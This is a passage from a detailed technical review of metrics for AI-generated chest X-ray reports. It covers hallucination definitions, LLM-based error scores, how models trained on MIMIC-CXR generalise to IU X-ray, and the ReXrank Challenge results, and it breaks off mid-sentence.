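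Omissions are harder to interpret because hospitals differ in whether their radiologists list every absent finding. A missing "no pneumothorax" may look like an oversight at a hospital where they do, but it is normal at one where they write "no other significant findings". In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the report generated for an injured patient lacks the sentence ruling out a displaced rib fracture and a pneumothorax. The reviewer inserts it and rates the omission as not actionable.

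Most label scores treat a finding that the report rules out the same as one it doesn't mention. CheXbert can label a finding as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned, but the usual F1 score uses only the positive labels.

RadGraph F1 records that a finding is absent, but this may hardly affect the score. Candidate B, which denies the effusion, scored 0.61 when marked up by hand. Deleting the denial leaves "Heart size normal. No pneumothorax.", which scores 0.62. The denial may even get a higher RaTEScore than an omission, since "no effusion" can earn partial credit for naming the right condition, while leaving the effusion out earns none.

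### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Ostmeier and colleagues use "hallucinations" for invented findings, such as a small right pleural effusion that a generator keeps reporting but that is not in the reference reports. Huang and colleagues use "hallucinated" for mentions of earlier X-rays. These mentions are unsupported statements, meaning that the input could not justify them even if they were true.

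A statement can be unsupported without being an invented finding, and vice versa. Suppose a patient has a left effusion that has not changed for a month, and a generator that has seen only today's X-ray writes "Stable left pleural effusion." The statement is true, but "stable" is unsupported because a single X-ray cannot show that the effusion has not changed. If the patient has no effusion, "Left pleural effusion" is an invented finding, even though a single X-ray could support that kind of claim.

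A published hallucination rate can change severalfold depending on which meaning of "hallucination" is used. Suppose that out of 100 generated reports, 10 contain an invented disease and 30 refer to an earlier X-ray that the model never saw, including 5 that do both. The rate is 10% if only invented diseases count, 30% if only references to unseen X-rays count, and 35% if either counts. Rates also depend on whether researchers count reports or sentences, and on whether reviewers look at the image or only at the reference report. Neither meaning includes omissions, so shorter reports can lower the rate.

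### Comparisons with X-rays the model never saw

References to earlier X-rays are the clearest case of unsupported statements. Many patients in MIMIC-CXR have several studies, so their radiologists write "unchanged" or "improved". A generator trained to predict the next word in these reports learns to write the same words, even if it receives only the current image, which cannot show whether anything has changed. Anyone who knows that the generator received only that image can spot the error without a reference report.

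The six error types catch an invented comparison only some of the time, because they depend on whether the reference report makes a comparison, not on whether the generator had an earlier image to compare. If a generator reproduced the "Stable blunting" of the Indiana report, a reviewer would find no comparison error. If it wrote only "blunting", which is all it could see, the reviewer could mark a missing comparison. On such studies, the error count can favour a generator that guesses.

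It is debatable how serious these references to nonexistent earlier studies are. Huang and colleagues asked their radiologists to label them "Invalid comparison", but treated them as not actionable when calculating severity. *ReXErr-v1* similarly describes them as easier to detect than false findings and omissions, which it considers more dangerous and says often go unnoticed. Treating these references as less serious seems right for "heart size unchanged", but is less convincing when "stable" could persuade a doctor that a lung nodule needs no follow-up, or when the report describes a new pneumonia as old.

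In an early attempt to fix this, Vignav Ramesh and colleagues removed references to earlier X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR reports in 2022, so that a generator trained on the edited text would have fewer to imitate. But such a generator does not learn to describe change, which is a large part of what doctors want from a follow-up X-ray. Some newer generators, including the one Raghaw and colleagues built, take earlier X-rays as input, so their comparisons can be legitimate. They still have to avoid comparisons when no earlier X-ray is available, as in IU X-ray.

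### Scores that list the errors

Radiologists cannot check every report from every new model, so several groups have had language models do the counting. GREEN gives a language model the reference, the generated report and the six error types. The model lists the significant errors, the insignificant errors and the matched findings, and a program then calculates

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{M}{M + \sum_{i=1}^{6} E_i}$$

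where $M$ is the number of matched findings and $E_i$ is the number of significant errors of type $i$. The score is 0 if nothing matches. Insignificant errors have no effect.

To build it, Ostmeier and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of reports from six collections, including MIMIC-CXR, IU X-ray and PadChest. They then trained a smaller model, with about 7 billion parameters, to produce the same kind of analysis. A hospital can run this model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send confidential reports elsewhere.

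Candidate B repeats the reference's wording but denies the effusion. It has two matching findings (heart size and pneumothorax) and one significant error, so its GREEN score should be $2/(2+1) = 0.67$. If the language model lists the denial as both an omission and a false finding, the score is 0.50. Candidate A, which is correct but reworded, should get 3 out of 3, or 1.00. Candidate C has the wrong size and the wrong side, so it should get $2/(2+2) = 0.50$. Unlike BLEU and RadGraph F1, GREEN ranks the correct report first.

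Even so, 0.67 is a high score for a report that denies the only abnormality. The score also depends heavily on how much normal anatomy the reference describes. If both reports had five more matching normal statements, B would score $7/8 = 0.88$. If the reference consisted only of "Small left pleural effusion" and B only of the denial, B would score 0. The clinical mistake is the same in all three cases, so a generator's GREEN score could change between two hospitals just because one has longer reports. And if the language model classified the small effusion as clinically insignificant, B would score 1.

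GREEN's counts also depend on the accuracy of the model that makes them. In a sample analysis from the training data, the reference describes "faint" infiltrates in the "upper middle" right lung and the candidate describes "subpleural" ones in the "upper dorsal" right lung. GPT-4 lists only the change of location, not the omission of "faint". The training prompt also includes an instruction to evaluate only findings that appear in both reports. This would exclude most false findings and omissions if GPT-4 took it literally, but it evidently did not, since GREEN's output includes both.

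FineRadScore has a language model correct the generated report line by line until its content matches the reference. The model can leave a line alone, rewrite it, delete it or insert a new one, and it gives each correction one of four severity levels. Huang and colleagues assign the levels 1 to 4 points and add up the points, so a lower total is better. Candidate B needs one correction, worth perhaps 2 or 3 points. Extra normal statements would not dilute that error the way they do in GREEN.

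But FineRadScore is sensitive to wording. When Huang and colleagues gave it pairs of reports with the same meaning in different words, GPT-4 made 0.75 unnecessary corrections per report and Claude 3 Opus made 3.5. Most had the lowest severity, but they still add to the score. Other researchers also calculate the score differently. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, counted the lines that needed correction and ignored severity, so published FineRadScores may not be on the same scale.

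CheXprompt is the simplest of these scores. In *Towards a clinically accessible radiology multimodal model*, Zambrano Chaves, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to count the six types of error and separate significant errors from insignificant ones. The counts also give the share of reports without errors, which is easy to understand. Only 6.8% of the reports that their own generator, LLaVA-Rad, wrote for the MIMIC-CXR test set had no significant error. The choice of language model matters here too, since GPT-3.5 Turbo counted far too many errors.

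### Agreement with radiologists' counts

All three scores agree fairly well with the radiologists on the 200 ReXVal pairs. The table gives Kendall's tau between each score and the total number of errors, and includes RadCliQ for comparison.

| Score | Result for each report | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| RadCliQ-v1 | Weighted mix of similarity scores | 0.61 |
| GREEN | Score from 0 to 1 | 0.63 |
| GREEN, errors only | Number of errors | 0.79 |
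| FineRadScore with GPT-4 | Sum of severity points | 0.70 |
| FineRadScore with Claude 3 Opus | Sum of severity points | 0.74 |
| CheXprompt | Number of errors | Above 0.75 |

GREEN's formula lowers its agreement from 0.79 to 0.63, largely because the test is about the number of errors, while the formula also counts matched findings and ignores minor errors. The lower agreement does not make the formula worse. Ostmeier and colleagues also asked two radiologists which of two generated reports they preferred. GREEN's score matched their preference 62% of the time and the error count matched it 57% of the time, but the sample was too small to establish a difference.

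In a stricter comparison, Zambrano Chaves and colleagues left out one of six radiologists at a time and averaged the error counts of the other five. The radiologist left out differed from that average by 0.71 errors per report, and CheXprompt, using GPT-4 Turbo, differed by 0.55. CheXprompt is therefore about as good as a radiologist at estimating how many errors a report has. This doesn't show that it finds the same errors, since two reviewers can each count two errors and have none in common. GREEN's results by error type give some reason for caution, because its counts of wrong locations were further from the radiologists' average than those of any of the six individual radiologists.

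The bigger concern is that all these results come from the same 200 pairs of radiologists' reports. When Xu and colleagues tested GREEN on reports written by generators, it agreed much less well with radiologists. Calamida and colleagues' own score agreed well with the ReXVal counts but not with their radiologists' counts on generated reports from IU X-ray. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* tested a generator on the same collection and concludes that experts still need to check for wrong sides, inverted negations and important omissions. A good result on ReXVal is therefore weak evidence that a score will count errors correctly at an unfamiliar hospital.

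### Ran Score and rare abnormalities

A generator can miss most cases of a rare disease without much effect on its average error count. *Ran Score* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) addresses this by returning to labels. It uses a language model, Qwen3-14B, to label the generated and reference reports for 21 findings, then takes the macro F1, which gives each finding equal weight, however rare. The seven findings it adds to CheXbert's 14 include emphysema, lung cavities and cysts, and abnormalities of the windpipe. The list still has no label for free air under the diaphragm, and placing an effusion on the wrong side would not lower the score.

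Six chest radiologists labelled 300 MIMIC-CXR reports, and the team revised the instructions to Qwen3-14B until its labels agreed closely with the radiologists'. Its macro F1 rose from 0.753 to 0.956. The final score is probably optimistic, because the team used the same 300 reports to improve the instructions and to measure the result. Some labels were also very rare. The published figures imply that the perfect F1 for pneumothorax rests on only seven reports with that finding. The team compares 0.956 with 0.798 for CheXbert, but 0.798 is also the average that CheXbert's developers published for a different set of reports, so the team may not have tested both programs on the same reports.

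Ran Score does not solve the problem of telling denied findings from unmentioned ones. The radiologists' rules reserve 0 for findings that a report clearly rules out, and the team excluded uncertain findings. But the program must assign 0 or 1 to every label, so unmentioned findings presumably get 0 too.

The team then scored seven generators on 3,000 other MIMIC-CXR studies. The best, LLM-RG4, had a micro F1 of 0.50 but a Ran Score of 0.33. PromptMRG had a micro F1 of 0.42 and a Ran Score of 0.18. Both evidently do much worse on rare findings than on common ones, which the micro average largely hides.

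A low F1 can come from invented findings as well as missed ones, and precision and recall are needed to tell them apart. The study's table and text give these two figures the opposite way round. According to the table, LLM-RG4 has a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.45, so it misses more findings than it invents. The text gives 0.56 as the recall, which would mean it invents more than it misses.

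## Does a model trained on MIMIC-CXR stay accurate on IU X-ray?

Researchers usually use IU X-ray to test whether a generator trained on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital, works on data from elsewhere. Most of the model's scores are higher on IU X-ray than on MIMIC-CXR, but macro F1, which weights rare and common findings equally, is lower. Both differences can occur even if the model detects disease equally well on the two datasets.

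### Five zero-shot tests

CXRMate is the oldest of the five models. Nicolson, Dowling and colleagues trained it on MIMIC-CXR alone and used IU X-ray only for testing (*Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-ray Report Generation*, 2023). The model takes all the images from a study and the report on the patient's previous study, if there is one. IU X-ray has no previous studies for its patients, so the model received a placeholder instead. The test covered the 3,331 IU X-ray studies that have both a findings and an impression section.

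CXRMate's macro F1 was 0.357 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.277 on IU X-ray. *TransXplainRRG* (Mondal, Pham and colleagues, 2026) quotes the IU X-ray score along with results for two older models, whose macro F1 fell from 0.258 on MIMIC-CXR to 0.220 on IU X-ray and from 0.311 to 0.234. RadGraph F1 was slightly higher on IU X-ray for all three models.

The other four tests date from the second half of 2026. Mondal and colleagues' own generator, TransXplainRRG, takes the patient's clinical history as well as the X-ray. IU X-ray has no history section, so they supplied the indication instead. *UR2-MLLM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that produces a chain of reasoning before the report and returns to a region of the image whenever the reasoning is uncertain. *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision–Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026)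 presents CheXLoc, a small model with 282 million parameters. Its training gives more weight to report words that name anatomy or findings than to filler words. *AR-RRG* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines a lesion detector with a search through old reports. It retrieves one similar report as a template and a few stock phrases for each lesion, and a language model turns these into the new report.

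| Model | Test set size, MIMIC-CXR / IU X-ray | Macro F1 | Micro F1 | RadGraph F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMate | 1,624 / 3,331 | 0.357 → 0.277 | – | 0.272 → 0.291 | 0.079 → 0.046 |
| TransXplainRRG | 398 / 3,337 | 0.393 → 0.234 | 0.559 → 0.484 | 0.236 → 0.234 | 0.168 → 0.064 |
| UR2-MLLM | 3,858 / 590 | 0.140 → 0.085 | 0.630 → 0.742 | 0.215 → 0.260 | 0.067 → 0.071 |
| CheXLoc | 3,852 / 2,955 | – | – | 0.329 → 0.240 | – |
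| AR-RRG | 3,403 / a random fifth, drawn three times | – | – | – | 0.152 → 0.201 |

Each cell lists the MIMIC-CXR score first, and a dash means one of the two scores is missing. Scores can only be compared within a row, because the teams used different test sets and probably different versions of RadGraph F1.

Macro F1 fell in every test that included it, by 22% for CXRMate and by about 40% for TransXplainRRG and UR2-MLLM. The other scores rose in some tests and fell in others, so the choice of score can determine whether these models appear to generalise. TransXplainRRG's GREEN score, which is not in the table, nearly doubled from 0.327 to 0.605 even though its macro F1 fell. CheXLoc's 1/RadCliQ fell from 1.226 on the 2,347 MIMIC-CXR studies that ReXrank uses to 1.073 on IU X-ray.

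All five tests are zero-shot with respect to the developers' own training, but some of the models include parts that others pretrained. UR2-MLLM starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general model for images and text, and CheXLoc uses an image encoder that other researchers pretrained on 838,336 images from MIMIC-CXR and other sources.

### Does training in Indiana help?

AR-RRG's result is the most surprising of the five. Without training on Indiana reports, it scored a BLEU-4 of 0.201, higher than all 15 generators in the comparison that had trained on them. The best of those, JPGR, scored 0.193. AR-RRG apparently reproduced more four-word runs from the Indiana reports than these models did.

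This result warrants caution because the other zero-shot BLEU-4 scores are far lower, from 0.046 for CXRMate to 0.098 for PromptMRG, the only other zero-shot model in the AR-RRG comparison. AR-RRG's language model also trained only on abnormal MIMIC-CXR studies, although a retrieved template could supply the wording of a normal report. BLEU is sensitive to how researchers prepare the text, so a difference in preparation might explain some of the gap. The team calculated CheXbert F1 and RadGraph F1 for MIMIC-CXR but only word-overlap scores for IU X-ray, so the result provides little evidence about clinical accuracy there.

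TransXplainRRG provides a better test of what local training adds, because Mondal and colleagues also trained a version on Indiana reports and evaluated it on 668 Indiana studies. Compared with the zero-shot version, the local version raised BLEU-4 from 0.064 to 0.228 and ROUGE-L from 0.222 to 0.438, while GREEN changed little, from 0.605 to 0.593. Micro F1 rose from 0.484 to 0.655, but macro F1 fell from 0.234 to 0.182. These results would fit a local version that learned Indiana's phrasing and described more studies as normal, without getting better at rare findings. The two versions were tested on different sets of studies, so some of the difference may reflect differences between the patients.

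The ReXrank tables contain three more such comparisons. Zhang and colleagues ran 24 generators on 2,347 MIMIC-CXR studies and 590 IU X-ray studies, and three of the generators have one version trained on each dataset.

| Generator | Trained on | 1/RadCliQ, IU X-ray | GREEN, IU X-ray | 1/RadCliQ, MIMIC-CXR | GREEN, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoERad | IU X-ray | 1.922 | 0.665 | 0.643 | 0.174 |
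| MoERad | MIMIC-CXR | 1.020 | 0.584 | 0.726 | 0.240 |
| CvT2DistilGPT2 | IU X-ray | 1.283 | 0.686 | 0.613 | 0.164 |
| CvT2DistilGPT2 | MIMIC-CXR | 1.126 | 0.682 | 0.719 | 0.268 |
| VLCI | IU X-ray | 1.381 | 0.698 | 0.599 | 0.210 |
| VLCI | MIMIC-CXR | 0.913 | 0.474 | 0.680 | 0.256 |

On IU X-ray, the version of each model trained on IU X-ray always has a higher 1/RadCliQ than the version trained on MIMIC-CXR. For CvT2DistilGPT2, this advantage seems to be mostly in wording, because the two versions have almost the same GREEN score and the MIMIC-CXR version does better on FineRadScore and on SembScore (0.609 against 0.548). For VLCI, however, the MIMIC-CXR version is clearly worse on GREEN too.

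Accuracy falls more when models trained on IU X-ray are tested on MIMIC-CXR. MoERad-IU has the best 1/RadCliQ of all 24 generators on IU X-ray, 1.922, but one of the worst on MIMIC-CXR, 0.643. That is not far ahead of the 0.558 scored on MIMIC-CXR by GPT-4V, a general-purpose OpenAI model with no special training in radiology reports. Clinical content also suffers. On MIMIC-CXR, the three generators trained on IU X-ray have SembScores 30% to 42% below those of their counterparts trained on MIMIC-CXR.

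This asymmetry is not surprising, because the small Indiana collection gives a generator few chances to learn how to describe very sick patients. The Boston data include plenty of normal X-rays as well as sick patients, so a generator trained on them mainly needs to avoid reporting too much disease in Indiana. MoERad-IU's score of 1.922 therefore shows only how well a model works on the collection it was trained on. The same caution applies to the main version of UniRG-CXR, which was also trained on Indiana reports.

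### Why the scores move

On ReXrank, 23 of the 24 generators score better on IU X-ray than on MIMIC-CXR, as measured by 1/RadCliQ. The exception, LLM-CXR, is last on both. The likely reason is that IU X-ray's reports are easier to match, since it would be odd for nearly every model, including those trained on MIMIC-CXR, to interpret IU X-ray's images more accurately.

About 54% of the usual IU X-ray test split is normal, compared with 11% of the MIMIC-CXR test split on the stricter count. A few stock sentences will closely match many of the normal reports, and the abnormal studies have less to describe than those in MIMIC-CXR. IU X-ray reports also contain fewer comparisons with earlier X-rays. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model will struggle to reproduce such comparisons without those X-rays.

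MedVersa, the leading model on MIMIC-CXR, has a better composite score on IU X-ray but a lower score on one component. Its 1/RadCliQ rises from 1.103 on MIMIC-CXR to 1.460 on IU X-ray, a 32% improvement (24% if measured in RadCliQ itself), while its RadGraph F1 falls from 0.273 to 0.235. The other two components of RadCliQ improve enough to outweigh that fall, with BERTScore rising from 0.448 to 0.527 and SembScore from 0.466 to 0.606. So MedVersa's reports match the references more closely overall on IU X-ray than on MIMIC-CXR, but share fewer specific clinical terms and relations with them. The drop in RadGraph F1 might mean that MedVersa gets more details wrong, or just that Indiana's radiologists use other terms.

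GREEN scores change even more. MedVersa's rises from 0.374 on MIMIC-CXR to 0.631 on IU X-ray, and GPT-4V's rises from 0.161 to 0.651. GPT-4V therefore goes from less than half of MedVersa's score to slightly above it. Credit for matching statements of normal findings can thus hide a large difference in how well models describe disease.

The fall in macro F1 is also ambiguous, because F1 depends on how common a finding is. Suppose a generator reports an effusion in 60% of the patients who have one and in 5% of those who don't, and this never changes. At a hospital where 30 of every 100 patients have an effusion, it gets 18 true positives, 3.5 false positives and 12 false negatives:

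$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 18}{2 \times 18 + 3.5 + 12} = 0.70$$

At a hospital where only 4 of every 100 have one, it gets 2.4 true positives, 4.8 false positives and 1.6 false negatives:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 2.4}{2 \times 2.4 + 4.8 + 1.6} = 0.43$$

The generator detects effusions equally well in both places. Most findings are rarer in Indiana than in Boston, so macro F1 should fall there even if the generator detects them just as well. CXRMate's drop from 0.357 to 0.277 is small enough that the mix of patients might explain all of it. Checking this would require two rates for each finding at each hospital: the share of real cases the generator reports, and the share of patients without the finding for whom it reports one anyway.

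### What a model would score by always writing "normal"

A useful yardstick is a program that ignores the X-ray and writes "No acute abnormality" every time. CheXbert would label all of its reports "No Finding" and mark none of the other 13 labels as present. Let $p$ be the share of studies whose reference report is also labelled "No Finding", and $k$ the average number of positive labels in the other reference reports. A normal study then produces one true positive and no errors. An abnormal study produces one false positive (for "No Finding") and $k$ false negatives. This gives

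$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{(1-p)(1+k)}{14}$$

$$\text{micro } F_1 = \frac{2p}{2p + (1-p)(1+k)}, \qquad \text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{14} \times \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

if accuracy means the share of all 14 yes-or-no labels that agree. The macro formula has only one term because F1 is zero for every label except "No Finding".

The value of $p$ is about 0.54 in the usual test split and 0.40 in the whole collection. For patients with mild disease, a value of $k$ between 1 and 2 seems a reasonable guess.

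| Score of the always-normal program | Usual test split of 590 | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% to 93% | 87% to 91% |
| Micro F1 | 0.44 to 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.40 |
| Macro F1 | 0.050 | 0.041 |

On the 590 studies, UR2-MLLM scored 92.58 for accuracy, 74.15 for micro F1 and 8.45 for macro F1, all out of 100. Chen and colleagues used the 14 CheXpert categories, which include "No Finding", so the yardstick applies to these scores.

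UR2-MLLM's high accuracy is within the range for a program that calls every X-ray normal without using the image. Its macro F1 of 8.45 is slightly above the program's 5.0. Macro F1 is the mean over 14 labels, so UR2-MLLM's 14 F1 scores add up to about 118. The program gets 70 for "No Finding" alone. If UR2-MLLM did at least as well on that label, its average F1 for the 13 others would be below 4. The five other models in the same comparison that have published Indiana label scores and lack a reasoning stage like UR2-MLLM's have lower macro F1 scores, from 4.66 to 6.22.

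Only the micro F1 is clearly better than the yardstick, and it is inconsistent with the accuracy and macro F1. An accuracy of 92.58% over 14 labels means $14 \times 0.0742 = 1.04$ wrong labels per study. With that many errors, a micro F1 of 0.7415 requires an average of 1.49 correct positive labels per study. But the macro F1 allows at most 1.18, because a label's F1 cannot be lower than the share of studies in which both reports have that label, so the correct positive labels per study cannot exceed the sum of the F1 values. UR2-MLLM's MIMIC-CXR results are inconsistent in the same way, requiring 2.54 correct positive labels per study when the maximum is 1.95.

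The three scores therefore can't all come from the same yes-or-no labels. The micro F1 may also count findings that both reports rule out, which would favour a model that lists many normal structures. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they averaged accuracy, so the cause of the mismatch remains unclear. Until someone recalculates the scores, neither the high accuracy nor the very low macro F1 is good evidence of how UR2-MLLM performs on IU X-ray.

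TransXplainRRG compares much better with the always-normal program. On almost the whole collection, its zero-shot micro F1 was 0.484, compared with at most 0.40 for that program, and its macro F1 was 0.234, compared with 0.041, so it must be detecting some real abnormalities. Its macro F1 is stronger evidence than an accuracy of 92.58%, even though it looks far less impressive.

### One model, five results

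MAIRA-2, Microsoft's report generator, has been a popular baseline, so there are five sets of IU X-ray scores for what should be the same model.

| Who ran the test | Studies | Macro F1 | Micro F1 | RadGraph F1 | 1/RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2's developers, as quoted by Mondal and colleagues | 3,306 | 0.319 | 0.525 | 0.271 | – |
| Mondal and colleagues | 3,199 | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.194 | – |
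| Liu and colleagues (CheXLoc) | 2,955 | – | – | 0.193 | 0.881 |
| Zhang and colleagues (ReXrank) | 590 | – | – | 0.233 | 1.298 |
| Chen and colleagues | 590 | 0.062 | 0.708 | 0.240 | – |

The choice of studies probably explains part of the spread. RadGraph F1 is nearly the same in the two later tests on most of the collection (0.194 and 0.193), and similar in the two tests on the 590-study split (0.233 and 0.240). The smaller split has a higher share of normal studies, and the always-normal program's micro F1 would also be about 0.14 higher there than on the whole collection. Results from 590 studies should not be ranked alongside results from more than 3,000, even though papers call both test sets "IU X-ray".

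But the choice of studies cannot explain why macro F1 fell from 0.319 in the original publication to 0.188 in Mondal and colleagues' rerun. The rerun had only 107 fewer studies, which dropped out when the team followed MAIRA-2's instructions for preparing the data. ROUGE-L, which is averaged over reports, also fell, from 0.274 to 0.197. Even if MAIRA-2 had copied the reference word for word in all 107 missing studies, adding them back would raise the rerun's ROUGE-L to only 0.22.

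A lack of earlier X-rays does not explain the decline either. Mondal and colleagues also reran MAIRA-2 on MIMIC-CXR without the earlier study that it can take as input. Its macro F1 was 0.229, 45% lower than the 0.416 first published on a different test set, and they attribute the decline to the missing study. IU X-ray has no earlier studies to withhold, yet macro F1 there was still 41% lower than first published. Something common to both reruns seems a more likely cause.

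Scores for word overlap, clinical terms and labels all fell in the rerun, so a different way of calculating F1 cannot fully explain the drop. Either MAIRA-2 produced different reports in the rerun or the team compared them with different reference text. The reports could differ if the prompt, image files or generation settings changed. The reference text could differ if one team used the findings alone and the other included the impression. The published descriptions do not give enough detail to tell which of these occurred.

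Nicolson and colleagues give an example of how much the reference text can affect a generator's score. Many papers use a version of the MIMIC-CXR reports prepared in 2020 for an earlier generator, R2Gen. This version leaves out the impression and limits the findings to 100 tokens, a limit that shortens 10% of the reports in the test set. In one report, the missing text describes a loss of vertebral height. A generator that correctly reported this would get no credit and could lose points for inventing a finding. CXRMate's developers compared its reports with the full text instead.

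Reruns can also fail outright. In the CheXLoc comparison, MedVersa has a 1/RadCliQ of 0.505 on IU X-ray, against 1.460 on ReXrank. Its BLEU-2 is 0.000 and its RadGraph F1 is 0.008, both far below every other model's. A model that performs well on ReXrank would probably share more words with the reference reports, so the most plausible explanation is that the software was set up incorrectly. CheXLoc's lead over MedVersa on IU X-ray is therefore very weak evidence that CheXLoc is better. Its lead over MAIRA-2 is also doubtful, since MAIRA-2 scored 0.881 in this test and 1.298 on ReXrank.

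The ReXrank tables also appear to contain two clerical errors. They list MAIRA-2's GREEN score on IU X-ray as 0.194, but its other scores there are among the better ones, and Mondal and colleagues got 0.584 when they reran the model. On MIMIC-CXR, CXRMate and CXRMate-RRG24 have identical values for seven of the eight scores, although they are different models. Scores can also be mislabeled when one paper quotes another. Mondal and colleagues list CXRMate's BERTScore on MIMIC-CXR as 0.700, but Nicolson and colleagues' table gives its BERTScore as 0.280 and shows 0.700 for a different measure of similarity.

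### How much a high score can show

A good result on IU X-ray is reasonable evidence that a generator can handle mostly healthy patients at another American hospital. A model trained on Boston X-rays could easily fail this test by reporting the tubes, effusions and fluid-filled lungs that were common in its training data. If it scores well on several measures, and well above the always-normal program, it probably doesn't invent such findings very often. IU X-ray is therefore more useful for detecting invented findings than omissions.

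IU X-ray is a poor test of whether a generator finds serious disease. An experiment by Liu and colleagues on MIMIC-CXR suggests how much of a report's score can come from stock text. They replaced the X-ray with a blank image and left the other settings unchanged. In their example, CheXLoc then wrote a report with no abnormal findings. Its 1/RadCliQ over the whole test fell from 1.226 to 0.792, which is still higher than the 0.694 that MAIRA-2 scored on ReXrank with the real X-rays. The other models lost between 0.019 and 0.235, so some of them scored nearly as well without an image. A stock normal report would match many more of the references in IU X-ray than in the MIMIC-CXR test set, where few patients are normal.

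IU X-ray also has few sick patients, so a generator can miss every case of a disease and lose little accuracy. At the rate that Zech and colleagues reported for Indiana, the usual test split has about 22 pleural effusions. A generator that missed them all would get 22 of 8,260 labels wrong and lose 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, or 0.5 if it also wrongly labeled each of those reports "No Finding". At Mount Sinai's much higher rate, missing every effusion would lower accuracy by at least 3.3 points.

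## Does accuracy hold across many hospitals and on abnormal X-rays?

A good score on IU X-ray doesn't show that a generator will work at other hospitals or on sicker patients. The ReXrank Challenge V1.0, a competition that Zhang and colleagues ran from December 2024 to March 2025, tested both on a much larger scale. The leading generators did well on normal studies, but even the best made a serious error in more than half of its reports on abnormal ones. The models' rankings also varied a lot between hospitals, although this is weaker evidence than it looks.

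### The ReXrank Challenge

The competition compared 24 generators, of which eight were new submissions from five institutions and 16 were already on the ReXrank leaderboard. Each generator wrote the findings section for the 10,000 studies in the private ReXGradient test set, which come from 67 US sites. Zhang and colleagues list MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus and IU X-ray as the main training sources of the original 16 models, so the sites were probably new to most of the generators. The reference reports often mention earlier X-rays, but the organisers did not consistently supply them, even to models designed to use them.

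The published tables rank the models by FineRadScore, with GPT-4o making the corrections and rating the severity of each from 1 to 4. Instead of adding up these ratings, ReXrank keeps only the worst one in each report. If $s_{ij}$ is the severity of correction $j$ in report $i$, the score for $n$ reports is

$$\frac{1}{\text{FineRadScore}} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j s_{ij}}$$

A report with ten minor mistakes therefore scores better than one with a single serious mistake. The table gives the results for eight of the 24 models. Its second column converts the score back to the average worst rating.

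| Model | 1/FineRadScore | Average worst rating | 1/RadCliQ | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 0.475 | 2.11 | 1.008 | 0.532 |
| MAIRA-2 | 0.475 | 2.11 | 0.963 | 0.531 |
| Libra | 0.473 | 2.11 | 0.913 | 0.549 |
| MoERad-IU | 0.468 | 2.14 | 1.018 | 0.494 |
| CXRMate | 0.466 | 2.15 | 0.863 | 0.550 |
| BioMedGPT-IU | 0.450 | 2.22 | 0.771 | 0.388 |
| GPT-4V | 0.428 | 2.34 | 0.629 | 0.497 |
| LLM-CXR | 0.326 | 3.07 | 0.507 | 0.044 |

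The models' ratings were very close. BioMedGPT-IU ranked 19th, yet its average worst rating was only 0.12 above MedVersa's. Which model ranks first also depends on the metric, with MoERad-IU leading on 1/RadCliQ and CXRMate on GREEN.

Newer models have since overtaken the challenge models. Microsoft's *UniRG* reports that UniRG-CXR ranked first on the leaderboard on 22 January 2026. But UniRG-CXR was trained on ReXGradient-160K, the public collection from the same supplier, so its lead doesn't show how well it would work at new sites. In July 2026, *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* reported 73.0% for its best model on ReXGradient, using the developer's own score for findings and diagnoses. That score is not comparable with the challenge's, and the report acknowledges that a gap remains. The breakdowns below cover only the challenge models, which date from March 2025 or earlier.

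### Normal and abnormal studies

The challenge gives two rates for each model, the share of its reports with no actionable error and the share with no significant error. Both use FineRadScore's severity scale, which Huang and colleagues took from an earlier dataset of radiologists' corrections. A report has no actionable error if it needs no correction or if its worst correction is rated 1 ("not actionable"). It has no significant error if no correction is rated above 2 ("actionable nonurgent"), so significant errors are those rated 3 (urgent) or 4 (emergent).

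The published averages support these definitions. On abnormal studies, MAIRA-2 had no actionable error in 10.78% of its reports and no significant error in 41.98%. That leaves 31.20% with a worst rating of 2 and 58.02% with a worst rating of 3 or 4, so the average must be at least

$$1 \times 0.1078 + 2 \times 0.3120 + 3 \times 0.5802 = 2.47$$

The published average is 2.55. If a report with nothing to correct counts as 1, the difference implies that about 8% of the reports contained an emergent error.

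| Model | No significant error, normal studies | No significant error, abnormal studies | No actionable error, abnormal studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 89.01% | 43.32% | 11.70% |
| CXRMate-ED | – | 43.05% | 13.00% |
| MAIRA-2 | 91.95% | 41.98% | 10.78% |
| MoERad-IU | 90.21% | 38.06% | – |
| Libra | 89.10% | – | – |

A dash marks a rate that Zhang and colleagues show only in a chart.

MedVersa has the best result on abnormal studies, with 43.32% of its reports having no significant error. This standard is lenient, since a report could miss a lung nodule that needs follow-up and still pass. In their summary, Zhang and colleagues call this rate "error-free reporting", which overstates it. If errors that call for later action also count, only 11.70% of MedVersa's reports on abnormal studies pass, slightly fewer than CXRMate-ED's 13.00%.

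The high rates on normal studies are limited evidence of accuracy, because a program that always wrote a normal report would probably do better than any of these models. A normal study has no abnormality to miss. MoERad-IU, which was trained on the small Indiana collection, reached 90.21%, more than MedVersa. MAIRA-2's 91.95% also means that about 8 in every 100 of its reports on normal studies had an urgent or emergent error. Most of these errors were presumably invented findings, and each could lead to a scan or treatment that the patient didn't need.

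All these rates come from GPT-4o comparing two texts, not from radiologists looking at the X-rays, so the individual percentages are uncertain and differences of one or two points between models mean little. But the gap between normal and abnormal studies is around 50 points, and GPT-4o's mistakes probably don't account for most of it.

### How the mix of patients changes the result

Because the two rates are so far apart, a model's overall rate depends heavily on how many of a hospital's studies are normal. If $p$ is the share of normal studies, MAIRA-2's overall rate of reports without a significant error is

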